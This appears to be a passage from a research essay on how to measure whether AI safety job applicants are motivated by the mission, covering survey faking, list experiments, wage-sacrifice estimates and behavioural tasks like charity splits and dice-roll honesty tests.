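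Later surveys have mostly asked about beliefs. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about ten of them safety researchers, most of whom had attended the same fellowship in Cambridge. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. But someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still take a safety job for the salary. Mission motivation also doesn't require a belief in catastrophe. An engineer who tests models for their ability to spread misinformation may be as committed to reducing harm as one who fears extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most, 3% named threats to human existence, 11% malicious use and 9% misinformation.

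*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about their research methods and the obstacles to studying human subjects, not their motives. In the forum post *seeking participants for study of ai safety researchers*, a doctoral student at Boston College sought AI safety researchers for hour-long confidential interviews about how they find meaning and motivation. Interviews like these could reveal motives that a questionnaire leaves out, but not how common each one is.

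In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind. Most said they would leave their job if guaranteed an income equal to their current salary, but a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120% of it. Willingness to stay was equally common among high and low earners, and among office and manual workers. AI safety staff may say they would work even if they didn't need the money, but many people in other jobs would probably say the same.

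No known survey compares applicants for AI safety jobs with applicants for other jobs on a validated scale of work motives. Existing surveys suggest that alignment researchers who answer surveys are compassionate and worried about AI, and that other AI researchers care about interesting work, salary and social impact. Nobody has yet asked both groups the same questions about their motives, so we can't tell from these surveys whether safety work attracts people with different motives from other AI work.

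### Faking

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that look good rather than true ones. Job applicants have an obvious reason to do this. *Gender and race differences on incentivized personality measures* (2025) analyses an experiment on how much such a reason matters, which McGee and McGee first reported in 2024. Between 2014 and 2016, 474 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada took a personality test for a small flat fee. About a week later, they read a job advert and took the same test again, along with an intelligence test. This time, without ever telling anyone to fake their answers, the experimenters promised $25 to the student in each group of four who best met the hiring criteria.

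The two sets of scores were only weakly to moderately correlated, so the ranking of the students changed between sessions. If everyone had exaggerated by the same amount, the ranking would have stayed the same and an employer could have ignored the exaggeration. Students with the lowest scores in the first session tended to raise them most, and those with the highest scores raised them least. Some of this would happen without any faking, because a person near the top of a scale has little room to rise, and people with an unusually low score tend to score closer to the average the next time. Every student had the chance of a bonus in the second session, so the experiment can't completely separate these effects from faking.

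McGee and McGee also tried to find out what kind of person exaggerates. They measured intelligence, willingness to lie, manipulativeness and the habit of managing impressions, and found little evidence that any of these explained who changed their answers. So an employer can't easily correct the scores by adding a few questions to identify liars.

Faking also hurt some groups more than others. Differences between men and women largely disappeared when the bonus was at stake, but new gaps opened between white students and others, always favoring white students, who also won the bonus more often. McGee and McGee had not designed the experiment to study race, so these results need confirmation. One possible explanation is that people differ in what they think an employer wants. In AI safety, an applicant who has spent years on the field's forums knows which worries sound sophisticated, while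 an equally concerned engineer from outside the field may not.

The experiment tested personality rather than mission motivation. A motivation questionnaire is probably easier to fake, because applicants to a safety institute already know that they should care about safety. Suppose, for illustration, that in an anonymous survey, applicants who care about harm average 6.0 on a mission scale and the others average 4.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A randomly chosen applicant who cares would then score above a randomly chosen one who doesn't 86% of the time. This probability is called the AUC, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Now suppose that a job is at stake, and those who care raise their average to 6.4 while the others raise theirs to 6.2. If the standard deviations stay the same, the AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.56, which is only slightly better than guessing.

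A researcher can reduce the temptation by separating the survey from hiring. An outside university could send it after the employer has made its decisions, keep the individual answers and give the employer only averages. Small teams need extra care because, at an employer the size of METR, readers could identify someone from a report that breaks answers down by job, sex and year of joining, even without names. To follow people over time, the researcher can ask each person to create a private code and use it again two years later.

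An employer that insists on a hiring questionnaire can make applicants choose between statements that sound equally good. An applicant might have to decide whether "I like problems nobody has solved" or "I like work that other people rely on" describes her better. Faking is harder because neither answer is obviously the right one. But she gains a point for one motive only by losing one for another, and two applicants with the same preferences get the same score even if one cares intensely about both motives and the other hardly cares about either.

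### Motives people misjudge in themselves

People can describe their motives honestly and still be wrong. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI, remarked in 2026 that people's ideas of impact are tied to wealth and prestige. Someone who says she wants impact may picture herself leading a famous team, advising ministers and having money to spend on good causes. She isn't lying, because that is what impact means to her. The essayist and investor Paul Graham similarly thinks that prestige distorts even people's beliefs about what they enjoy, so they work on what they wish they liked.

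The simplest remedy is to ask people how they would feel about a good outcome that brought them no reward. Almost everyone in the field will agree that they want their work to have an impact. Fewer may agree that they would be satisfied if the danger passed and nobody ever learned of their part in it, or if a rival team published the crucial result first. To answer, a person who wants both the result and the credit has to consider which matters more to her.

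Surveys can also ask people about choices they have already made. CSET asked which factors mattered in an ideal future job and which had mattered in choosing the job people took after their PhD. Social impact seemed less important in the past decision than in the ideal job, while 63% named location as a main reason for their past choice. The comparison is rough because people rated every factor for the ideal job but could pick only five for the past one. Still, it is easier to value social impact in a hypothetical job than to relocate for it. A survey of safety staff should therefore ask what other offers they had, which ones they nearly accepted, and why they made their final choice.

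Some researchers try to avoid both faking and self-deception by asking people about their colleagues. An evaluator might deny that she took her job for the prestige but say that half her team did. However, people may misjudge their colleagues' motives, since they can badly misjudge their colleagues' opinions. In AE Studio's survey, alignment researchers gave their own views and predicted those of the rest of the community. They greatly overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and they wrongly expected most of them to see safety and capabilities work as incompatible.

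### Hiding the answer in a count

A list experiment lets people admit to a motive without revealing it to anyone. The researcher randomly splits a sample into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I learned to program before I was 15" and "I have worked in more than one country", and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with those four statements and a fifth: "I want a safety job mainly because it will help me get a better-paid job in AI." If someone in this group answers "three", the researcher can't tell whether the fifth statement is one of the three.

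Suppose the group with four statements reports an average of 1.9 and the group with five reports 2.3. Because people were assigned at random, the groups should differ on the four harmless statements only by chance. The researcher therefore attributes the extra 0.4 to the fifth statement and estimates that 40% of people hold the hidden motive.

That estimate is very imprecise. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 20% to 60%. If the researcher had asked all 400 people directly and 40% had said yes, the interval would be about 35% to 45%. The counting method protects people by adding noise to their answers, so it needs a larger sample for the same precision. To get a margin of five points, she would need about 6,000 people, several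 times the size of the AI safety field. If all 1,100 people in the informal count of the field took part, the margin would still be about 12 points.

She can recover some precision by using two lists of harmless statements. Everybody answers both, but half the sample sees the sensitive statement in the first list and the other half sees it in the second. Each list gives an estimate, and she averages the two. If people's counts on the two lists are unrelated, the interval for 400 people narrows to between 26% and 54%.

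She would also ask another 200 people about the motive directly, to find out whether people hide it. If 25% admitted to it, the gap between 25% and 40% would suggest that many conceal it. But the interval for that gap would run from about minus 5 to plus 35 percentage points, so she could not rule out that everyone had been honest.

The method also depends on the choice of statements. If all four harmless statements are true of someone, she can report the hidden motive only by answering "five", which reveals that she has it. A good list therefore includes harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person. The sensitive statement also must not change how people count the others. A statement about using safety work to get rich stands out among statements about travel and childhood, and some people may lower their count to distance themselves from it. The researcher can make it less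 conspicuous by using ordinary career statements for the rest of the list.

Even a perfect list experiment estimates only what percentage of a group has a motive. It can't identify which members have it, so an employer can't use it to choose whom to hire. It also can't detect the motives of people who deceive themselves, because a person who sincerely believes she came for the mission will leave the hidden motive out of her count.

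### Comparing the scores

The researcher then compares the groups' average scores. In an invented survey, 100 applicants for safety jobs average 5.9 on a mission scale and 100 applicants for other AI jobs average 5.5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The difference is 0.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the safety applicants probably score higher, but perhaps only slightly. Smaller differences require more people to detect. As a rule of thumb, a study needs 16/d² people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations. That is 64 people per group for a difference of 0.5 and about 180 for 0.3, which may be more applicants of one kind than a small institute has in a year.

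She should compare people of similar age, country and career stage, since any of these could affect the scores. She should not adjust for how dangerous people think AI is, because that belief is one of the main reasons people want less harm from it, and adjusting for it would remove much of the difference she is looking for. She also needs to decide in advance which score matters most. Gagné's scale gives six, and if the two groups did not differ and the scores were independent, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one score would appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold.

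One person's score is much less certain than a group's average. On a scale with a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, which is good for a short questionnaire, two equally motivated people can differ by a point through chance. An institute could use such a scale to learn whether a new advert had brought in more committed applicants on average, but it should not use it to choose between a finalist who scores 6.2 and one who scores 5.5.

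## Measuring what people would give up in pay

Accepting a lower salary for a safety job is stronger evidence that someone cares about harm from AI than saying so, because it costs her money. Economists use the term "willingness to pay" for the amount of pay a person would give up to get a particular feature of a job. To estimate this amount for a job's mission, a researcher can ask people for the lowest salary they would accept (their reservation wage), have them choose between job descriptions, or compare the offers they received from real employers. But safety jobs differ from other jobs in more than their mission, so people may be accepting lower pay for interesting puzzles, pleasant colleagues or a job that looks good on a CV.

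### Asking for the lowest acceptable wage

A single reservation wage is a poor measure of mission motivation, because it also depends on what else a person could earn. Suppose Ana would need at least $200,000 a year to test models at a safety institute, and the same to do similar work on a capabilities team. Ben would need at least $260,000 from the institute and $320,000 from the capabilities team. The institute could hire Ana for less, but only Ben would give up pay for the mission ($60,000 a year). A researcher therefore needs both figures from each person. Alternatively, she can describe the mission to a random half of her sample and compare the two halves' average reservation wages.

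People also have reasons to misstate the figure. A candidate negotiating her pay asks for more than she would accept, and one who wants to seem devoted may ask for less. In 1964, Gordon Becker and two colleagues published a procedure that addresses both problems. The researcher offers a small real job, asks each person for the lowest pay she would accept, and then draws the pay at random. If the drawn pay is at least as high as her figure, she does the job for the drawn pay, and otherwise she doesn't get the job. This removes the temptation to misstate the figure, because it affects only whether she gets the job, not how much she earns for it.

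Only a true answer protects her from both losing work she wants and having to work for too little. Suppose she would do a day of testing for $400 or more. If she says she needs $500 and the draw is $450, she loses the job. If she says she needs only $300 and the draw is $350, she has to do it for $350.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, based an experiment on this procedure. Posing as a company, she offered a one-minute job interpreting an image, for up to 30 cents, to 434 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A control group of 92 read nothing about the company's values, and the other 342 each read one of four messages about its gifts to charity. The control group asked for 15.8 cents on average and the others for 14.0 cents, or 11% less. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would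 produce such a gap more than one time in twenty. Workers with perfect ratings from past employers reacted much more strongly. Without a message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and a message reduced that difference by about 6 cents.

Burbano suspects that these workers asked for less because the messages made the company seem trustworthy, which matters even to a selfish worker. If so, they may not have been giving up pay for charity at all. In two of the four messages, the company promised to donate 10 cents when the worker finished the job, while the other two described its giving in general. Workers who read about the 10 cents did not ask for clearly less than those who read the general messages. Workers who took the charity programme as a sign that the company would treat them well asked for nearly 4 cents less than those who didn't, though this is only a correlation.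 An applicant in AI safety could easily accept less from an institute for a similar reason, because she expects decent managers.

In a second experiment, Burbano worked with a real start-up that advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a website for freelancers. The 79 applicants in her sample named their own price. Those who had read that the company wanted to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, and the control group, who had not, bid $131, so the message appeared to cut bids by 44%. A few very high bids in the control group explain part of this gap. When Burbano excluded extreme bids and adjusted for differences between the workers, the gap shrank to between $28 and $33. Freelancers competing for a job usually ask for more than the minimum they would accept, so a lower bid could also mean that they expected more competition.

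A researcher could adapt the first experiment by offering AI engineers a paid day of model testing. She would tell a random half that the results go to a regulator that can delay the model's release, and the other half that the results go into a product brochure. Because both groups would do the same task, interest in the work could not explain a difference in the lowest pay they would accept. She could not get a yearly figure by multiplying the result by the number of working days, though, because a person who gives up $200 once may be unwilling to give up $50,000 every year.

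### Choosing between job descriptions

A choice experiment can deal with permanent jobs and large salaries because the jobs are hypothetical. The researcher lists the features that matter, such as pay, location, mission and how interesting the tasks are, gives each a few values, and combines the values at random into pairs of jobs. Each participant sees perhaps ten pairs and says which job they would take from each. Since the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate how much each one affects the choices.

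The usual statistical model, called a logit, gives each job a score by adding up points for its features. The larger the gap between two jobs' scores, the more often people choose the job with the higher one. In an invented experiment with AI engineers, a safety mission adds 0.8 points and each extra $1,000 of annual pay adds 0.02 points. These numbers are the mission coefficient and the pay coefficient, and dividing one by the other gives the pay that would exactly make up for losing the mission:

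value of the mission = mission coefficient / pay coefficient = 0.8 / 0.02 = 40, or $40,000 a year.

For two jobs that differ only in mission and pay, the model predicts these choices:

| Pay cut in the safety job | Engineers who choose it |
|---|---|
| none | 69% |
| $20,000 | 60% |
| $40,000 | 50% |
| $80,000 | 31% |

The $40,000 figure is imprecise because it combines the errors in two estimated coefficients. If each coefficient has a standard error of 15% and the errors are unrelated, the figure has a standard error of about 21% and a 95% confidence interval of about $23,000 to $57,000.

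Dividing by the pay coefficient also makes rich people look more devoted. Suppose engineers with large savings have the same mission coefficient of 0.8, but extra pay matters half as much to them, so their pay coefficient is 0.01. The formula gives a value of $80,000 for the mission, although these engineers care about it no more than their colleagues do. Researchers comparing groups should therefore publish both coefficients and ask participants about their savings and debts.

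The main weakness of choice experiments is that participants don't actually lose any pay. Burbano notes that people's answers to hypothetical questions don't always match their real decisions, particularly when the questions are about helping others. Participants who notice that every pair includes a safety job may also guess what the study is about and choose the answer that looks good. Varying several other job features at the same time makes the mission less conspicuous, but the pay cuts are still hypothetical.

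### The people behind the average

An average of $40,000 could describe very different groups. In one group of 100 engineers, each would give up to $40,000 in pay for the mission. In another, 80 would give up nothing and 20 would give up to $200,000. If an institute pays $100,000 less than the companies, nobody in the first group will take its jobs, but 20 people in the second will.

The researcher can look for such a split by letting the model's mission coefficient vary from person to person. A few hundred participants who each make ten or twelve choices may be enough to show roughly how many people would give up no pay and how many would give up a lot. The estimate for any one person is still very uncertain.

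Researchers have found large differences of this kind in other jobs. *Just Ask Them Twice* (2023) estimates how much students value the non-pay benefits of public-sector work. On its central estimate, about six in ten students saw some net benefit, and close to 15% valued these benefits at more than the average public-sector wage. An average would hide both the 15% and the about four in ten who saw no net benefit. Job stability was an important part of the attraction, so these figures do not measure devotion to public service.

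### Comparing one person's offers

Researchers can study real job offers instead of asking about hypothetical pay cuts. They ask each person to list all offers held at the same time, with the salary, bonus, shares, location and duties of each. They then compare offers made to the same person. Employers offer the strongest candidates both better pay and more attractive work, so comparing offers made to different people can hide how much pay someone would give up for work they prefer.

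For example, suppose a star engineer gets two safety offers at $300,000 and one capabilities offer at $340,000. A less experienced engineer gets one safety offer at $180,000 and two capabilities offers at $200,000. Each engineer would have to take a pay cut to work on safety, but safety jobs seem to pay about $13,000 more because the safety offers average $260,000 and the capabilities offers about $247,000.

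The economist Scott Stern used this approach in a 2004 study of biologists who had several job offers after their doctorates. He found that jobs with more freedom to do science, including freedom to publish, tended to pay less, even when he excluded university jobs. The result depended on comparing each biologist's own offers, as it would in the example of the two engineers.

Stern's result is an average discount across the market. In 2014, Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach qualified it by estimating how much extra pay individual scientists would need to give up publishing, with the other features of the job held constant. Some scientists wouldn't accept lower pay for the right to publish, and Burbano reports that the better-qualified ones would give up more pay than the others. An AI institute that offers freedom to publish could therefore attract strong researchers at a lower salary even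 if they don't care about its mission.

A person's decision about a job offer shows only a minimum or maximum for the pay they would give up. An engineer who accepts a safety job that pays $40,000 less than her best offer for capabilities work values the safety job's advantages at $40,000 or more. She might have accepted a cut of $100,000, but a researcher can't tell that from her choice. If she turns the safety job down, she values its advantages at less than $40,000. To estimate how willingness to give up pay varies, a researcher needs decisions from many people who faced pay gaps of different sizes.

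The method will probably also miss the most committed people. An engineer who would never work on capabilities doesn't apply to a capabilities team, so she has no second offer to compare. A researcher could ask her what a recruiter last offered her, or what a colleague with similar skills earns, but both are rough substitutes.

### Pay across whole labour markets

Without records of individual job offers, economists compare wages across employers. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, used administrative records on the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people in an online survey to rate how environmentally sustainable various industries were, and averaged the ratings for each of 95 industries. They then compared the wages of men in the same occupation and year, adjusting for education, family, region and scores on ability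 tests taken for military service.

Men in the most sustainable fifth of industries earned about 8% less than similar men in other industries. The gap was about 5% among men who had worked in both kinds of industry and about 10% among men who had always worked in one kind. This difference may mean that the men who care most about the environment never leave sustainable industries.

Krueger and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. Pay for men who started in sustainable industries did not grow fast enough for them to catch up, and a separate labour survey showed no sign that people in these industries worked shorter hours. Wealthier men were, if anything, slightly less likely to work there, so family money does not seem to explain how men could accept lower pay. An industry such as oil extraction may still pay well because it is very profitable. Comparing firms within the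 same industry is more convincing on this point. Pay was about 4% lower at the firms with the best environmental ratings, though this comparison covers mainly large, listed firms.

In the United States, how much pay workers give up for a social mission seems to depend on their education. *Values and Inequality* (Wilmers and Zhang, 2022) compared online job adverts that appealed to a social mission with other adverts that had exactly the same requirements. Jobs with a social mission offered lower pay when they required a degree, but pay was no different when they didn't. Wilmers and Zhang estimate that this discount narrows the overall pay advantage of a degree by around 5%, and they argue that graduates are more willing than other workers to give up pay for social impact. Most technical AI safety jobs recruit graduates, the group where the discount appeared, although the adverts came from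 the whole economy.

A wage gap can't show how much pay each worker would have given up. Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* illustrates the problem with a workplace where men prefer coffee and women prefer tea. If both drinks cost the employer the same, even strong preferences create no difference in pay. Similarly, if enough engineers prefer each kind of work, a company can fill its safety and capabilities teams at the same salary, even though some of the safety researchers might have accepted far less.

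### What people assume about a job

Choice experiments are also hard to interpret because people guess about things the job description doesn't mention. An engineer who reads that a job is in AI safety may also imagine thoughtful colleagues, little pressure to sell anything and an uncertain budget. The experiment then measures how much pay she would give up for the whole job she imagines.

Adrjan, Balgova and colleagues (2026), in *Job Ads as Signals*, tested for this by including a monthly public transport pass among the job features in a large choice experiment with German workers. Anyone can buy the pass at a known price, so nobody should give up much more than that in pay to get it from an employer. Yet many workers, including people who used public transport, valued it at more than twice its price. Their answers about other job features were similar to those in earlier studies, so they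 were not unusually careless. Earlier studies may well have had the same problem but lacked a known price to check the answers against.

In a separate experiment, Adrjan and colleagues asked workers what they believed about features that a job advert didn't list. Advertising the pass changed these beliefs, as did advertising common benefits such as working from home. Higher pay also changed them, for example by making people expect more stress. The effect of pay is especially problematic because the value of other features is measured against it. If people partly dislike a high salary because of what it suggests about the job, the pay coefficient will be too low, and the values calculated by dividing by it will be too high.

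Both kinds of error could affect the $40,000 estimate from the invented choice experiment. Suppose an extra $1,000 by itself is worth 0.025 points to the engineers, but the stress they expect with it takes away 0.005, so the experiment measures only 0.02. Suppose also that 0.2 of the mission's 0.8 points come from a belief that safety teams have kinder managers. The mission itself is then worth 0.6 / 0.025 = 24 times $1,000, or $24,000 a year, and the original estimate was two-thirds too high.

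A choice experiment for AI engineers could copy both parts of the German design. The researcher would add a benefit with a known price, such as a rail pass, and check whether engineers overvalue it. In a separate sample, a random half would see a job advert with a safety mission, and the other half would see the same advert without it. She would ask both groups what they expect about hours, stress, managers, job security and later pay. If the mission changes their expectations about managers, she could describe the managers in every job description and rerun the experiment. If engineers valued the rail pass at twice its price, that wouldn't justify halving the mission's estimated value, because a mission and a rail pass may lead people to assume different things about a job.

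### Pay cuts and equal pay in AI safety

When an engineer leaves an AI company for a public institute, an outsider can often see roughly how much salary she gives up. Suppose she moves from $300,000 to $175,000, a cut of $125,000 a year. The institute's better pension is worth $25,000 a year to her, and she would pay $20,000 a year for its shorter hours. She also expects the job to raise her later earnings by the equivalent of $30,000 a year. These benefits account for $75,000 of the cut, leaving $50,000 unexplained. If she also gives up shares, her sacrifice is larger.

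Even the remaining $50,000 may not all be for the mission, since she may also find the institute's tests more interesting or like working for the government. A researcher could ask how much she would have given up for an equally interesting government job unrelated to AI, such as detecting tax fraud. If she would have given up only $15,000, a reasonable estimate of what she would give up to work on AI safety in particular is about $35,000. Her answer is hypothetical, but it concerns a decision she recently had to think about carefully.

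Salaries inside an AI company may show nothing about how much pay safety researchers would give up to do their work. Suppose two of them each earn $350,000, the same as their colleagues in capabilities. One would need another $100,000 a year to move to capabilities, and the other would move for an extra $1,000. An outsider who sees that safety staff have given up no pay can't conclude that they would be unwilling to give up any.

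If a company did pay its safety staff less, the difference could be hard to find. In the pay comparison by Gardhouse and colleagues, base pay for senior technical roles at the companies varies by far more than $40,000, so a typical discount of that size could easily go unnoticed. Researchers would need to compare people with similar experience, in the same city, hired in the same year, and count bonuses and shares as well as salary. They should not adjust for job grade without checking how the company assigns grades. A company might pay everyone in a grade equally but hire safety researchers one grade lower than equally skilled capabilities researchers, and adjusting for grade would then hide the discount.

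The most useful records would come from people who had offers from both safety and capabilities teams at about the same time. The researcher could ask safety staff without a second offer how much more a capabilities team would have to pay them for equally interesting work. She should collect the answers herself and keep them from the company, because an employee who admits she would stay for $100,000 less has good reason to worry about her next pay review.

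## Measuring motives by behaviour in set tasks

In a set task, a researcher gives people a decision with real consequences and records what they do. Everyone faces the same decision, so their choices are easier to compare than choices about job offers, which differ from person to person. But the stakes are usually a few dollars, and people may behave differently when their careers are at risk.

### Dividing money with a charity

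The simplest task is to give people some money and ask how much they want to give to a charity. The charity can't return the favour, so they give up money for somebody else's benefit. Hanna and Wang (2014), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, tried this with 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India. Each student divided 50 rupees (about a dollar) between herself and one of seven well-known charities, and the researchers doubled whatever she gave. On average, students gave 20.7 of the 50 rupees.

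A gift to a health charity need not reflect concern about AI, because people who are generous to one recipient may not be generous to another. In *The right person for the right job* (Bigoni, Ploner and Vu, 2023), 160 Italian students divided 100 tokens, worth €4, between themselves and a charity, and another 100 between themselves and an anonymous fellow student. The average gifts were similar, at 32.3 and 29.7 tokens, but the correlation between a student's two gifts was only 0.28.

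A researcher interested in AI safety could let people choose where to give money. Suppose Dana and Eli each have $100 to keep or give away. Dana gives $60 to a malaria charity, and Eli gives $20 to a group that tests AI models. Dana is more generous, but only Eli gives anything to AI safety. Even this comparison could mislead, since Dana may worry about AI but think the group already has enough money.

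A well-paid engineer can also give away $100 just to look good. The researcher could raise the stakes cheaply by asking everyone how they would divide $2,000, then carrying out the decision of one randomly chosen participant in fifty. This costs her $40 per person on average, but each participant has to take seriously the possibility of losing $2,000.

### Working for a charity at a flat rate

People paid a flat amount have no financial reason to work hard. If they work hard anyway and a charity benefits, they may be doing it for the charity. Bigoni and colleagues tested this with the same students. They first measured how good each student was at a task by paying them to move as many sliders as possible to a set position on a computer screen in 150 seconds. They then made half of the students workers and the other half employers, and each employer chose one of two jobs for a worker. The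 standard job paid the worker 5 tokens per slider. The charity job paid the worker a flat 60 tokens, and each slider earned 8 tokens for the employer and 2 for a charity of the worker's choice.

Workers who had given more away worked harder in the charity job. Bigoni and colleagues estimate that a worker who had given nothing to either recipient completed fewer sliders in the charity job than in the standard one, by 64% of her first-stage score. For a worker who had given 50 tokens to each recipient, the gap was only about 12%. At the average first-stage score of 19 sliders, these gaps are about 12 and 2 sliders. The few students who had given away 80 tokens or more did not fit this pattern.

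Generous workers may have been working to benefit the employer rather than the charity, because the employer received four times as much from each slider. Gifts to the fellow student predicted effort at least as well as gifts to the charity did. An evaluator might similarly work late because she likes her manager. The experiment also had no flat-rate job without a charity, so we can't tell how hard these students would have worked out of habit or politeness. The workers also knew when they made their gifts that an employer might see them, which gave them a reason to care how the gifts looked.

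Some employers saw the gifts, but this hardly helped them. Over three rounds they earned 117 tokens on average, compared with 122 for employers who knew nothing about their workers. In the last round the informed employers earned more, 136 tokens against 120, but chance could explain the difference. Only the selfish employers seemed to take a worker's generosity into account, and the evidence for that was weak.

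### Extra work on a task close to the job

Moving sliders has little to do with AI safety, so a researcher could use a real safety task instead. She could pay AI engineers to check a model's answers for dangerous instructions for an hour, then let them continue unpaid for as long as they liked. She would tell a random half that a developer will fix any further faults they find, and the other half that nobody will use the extra results. Engineers in the second group who continue presumably enjoy the task or have nothing better to do. If the first group continues for longer on average, the additional time is a sign of mission motivation.

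Suppose applicants for safety jobs work an extra 30 minutes on average when the results are useful and 20 when they aren't, while applicants for other AI jobs work an extra 24 and 20. Both groups seem equally interested in the task, but usefulness adds 10 minutes among the safety applicants and only 4 among the others.

If the standard deviation is 25 minutes, the researcher would need about 540 people in each of the four groups for an 80% chance of detecting that 6-minute difference. That is over 1,000 applicants for safety jobs alone, about as many people as work in the whole field. She could get more information from each person by asking everyone to divide an hour between dull checks that a developer will use and an absorbing puzzle that nobody needs solved. People would then have to choose directly between the mission and an interesting task, though it would also be more obvious which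 answer looks good.

The time people spend on unpaid work is also an unreliable measure of motive. Some people have less time to spare, so a parent who has to collect a child at five o'clock will stop early however much she cares about the work. Applicants who think the employer is timing them will also keep going, even if they don't care at all.

### Honesty about private dice rolls

Honesty and concern about AI risk don't always go together, so an evaluator's honesty has to be measured separately. Hanna and Wang measured honesty by asking students to each roll a die 42 times in private and write down the results. They paid half a rupee per point, so a student could earn from 21 rupees for all ones to 126 for all sixes. The students knew that nobody could prove any one of them had lied.

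Honest reports would have averaged 147 points. The students reported 168 on average, and 34% reported 173 or more, a total that only about 1% of honest people would reach. Students were 4.2 percentage points more likely to want a government job for each standard deviation increase in their reported dice total, and about 4 percentage points more likely for each standard deviation increase in the amount they kept instead of giving to the charity. Scores on two ability tests were unrelated to the dice totals, so a government that hired applicants only on ability would get neither more nor less honest employees.

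More direct measures of dishonesty worked less well. In another game, students could earn more by sending a false message to a fellow student, and 30% lied every time they had the chance. Lying did not predict who wanted a government job, possibly because research staff could see the messages. Questions about bribery and cheating gave inconsistent results. For example, students who thought businesses in India have to pay bribes were less likely to want government work.

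Hanna and Wang tested whether the dice task predicts behaviour outside a classroom by giving it to 165 government nurses, whom they paid in sweets because they could not pay officials in cash. Researchers had already made surprise visits to the nurses' clinics over two years. Nurses whose dice totals were above the median were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they were due at work. Their totals did not predict whether the doctor at the same clinic was missing, so the result probably doesn't just reflect badly run clinics. Nobody has done a similar check with AI evaluators, for example by testing whether those who inflate their dice rolls also leave awkward results out of their reports.

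### Opposite results in India and Denmark

*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found that Danish students who wanted public jobs were more honest than other students. The students tried to guess dice rolls, and an honest player guesses right one time in six. CPH Post's *Finance sector attracts dishonest students study finds* (2019) quotes Harmon as saying that students who wanted public jobs cheated 10 percentage points less than those who wanted private ones. Players only need to lie when they guess wrong, which happens five times in six, so this gap would appear as a difference of about 8 points in the share of guesses they claimed were right.

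Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, had 441 prospective public employees in Denmark play a dice game and found that those who cheated more scored much lower on public service motivation. They also tested 1,091 prospective public employees in ten countries and found that average dishonesty was higher where corruption was more common.

The most convincing explanation for the opposite results is that dishonest people in both countries want money and go where they expect to find it. Barfort and colleagues found that the dishonest Danes were more interested in pay and preferred better-paid private jobs. In India, students with high dice totals also expected higher wages in their first job, but a government post there can bring bribes or a salary for days not worked.

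In Hanna and Wang's model, a person prefers government work if k + g(P, C) > f(A), where k is the government salary and f(A) is what someone of ability A could earn in the private sector. The extra value the person gets from a government job, g, rises with their wish to serve the public, P, and their readiness to cheat, C.

Suppose the government pays 100 and private employers pay 120. In a corrupt system, a dishonest person who can collect 30 in bribes gets 130 from government work and chooses it. In a clean system, she would get only 100, so she takes a private job. An honest person who values public service at 25 chooses the government in a clean system. If corrupt colleagues would ruin most of her work, she may value the service at only 10 and take a private job instead. This could explain why generous Indian students preferred private jobs.

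Two countries are too few to confirm this explanation. India and Denmark also differ in how they recruit officials and in how secure and prestigious government jobs are, and the students in each country played different games. About 80% of the Indian sample studied commerce. A better test would compare government jobs with different opportunities for bribery in the same country.

If the explanation is right, whether evaluation and oversight roles attract honest people depends on what a dishonest evaluator could gain. A modestly paid job with no favours to sell should appeal mostly to people who want to do it properly. If companies later rewarded lenient evaluators with well-paid posts, the same job could appeal to people willing to be lenient.

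### One person's total and a group's average

The original dice task had each Swiss student roll once, so it could measure how much the group cheated but not whether a particular student had. Hanna and Wang used 42 rolls because luck matters less in a longer series, although it still matters a good deal. One fair roll has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 35/12, so the sum of 42 rolls has a mean of 147 and a standard deviation of √(42 × 35/12), or about 11.

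Suppose an applicant adds 10 points to her true total. She will report 157 on average, but about one honest person in five gets at least 157 by luck. The total distinguishes people who add 10 points from honest people with an AUC of only about 0.74. Now suppose that 400 people each add 10 points. The standard error of their average is 11/√400, or about 0.55, so an average of 157 is 18 standard errors above the honest average of 147, and the researcher can be certain that the group cheated but can't identify which individuals did.

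An employer who ignored this would misjudge many applicants. Suppose 20 out of 200 applicants add 10 points each and the rest report honestly. If the employer rejects everyone with 173 points or more, it catches only about two of the cheats and also rejects about two honest people. If it lowers the limit to 157, it catches about half of the cheats but also rejects some 35 honest people. To keep both kinds of error down to 5%, it would need about 560 rolls from each applicant, assuming that cheats kept inflating their results at the same rate.

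A high total is stronger evidence of cheating in a group where cheating is common. Only about 1% of honest people would reach 173 points by luck. Among the Indian students, 34% reported at least that many, so at least 97% of those high totals were probably inflated. Only 9% of the nurses did, and as many as one in nine of them could have been lucky. Two students reported 42 sixes in a row, which is almost impossible by luck.

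People applying for a job would probably cheat less than the students did, because they have more to lose. A dishonest applicant who suspects that the employer will see her total can report something close to 147 and give up a few dollars. The task is therefore useful only when an outside researcher runs it and participants believe that no employer will see their results. Even then, a study of 60 applicants for safety jobs and 60 for other AI jobs could reliably detect only a gap of about 6 points or more, because the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. People also differ in how much they cheat, which would make both figures somewhat higher.

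### Behavioural measures in real hiring

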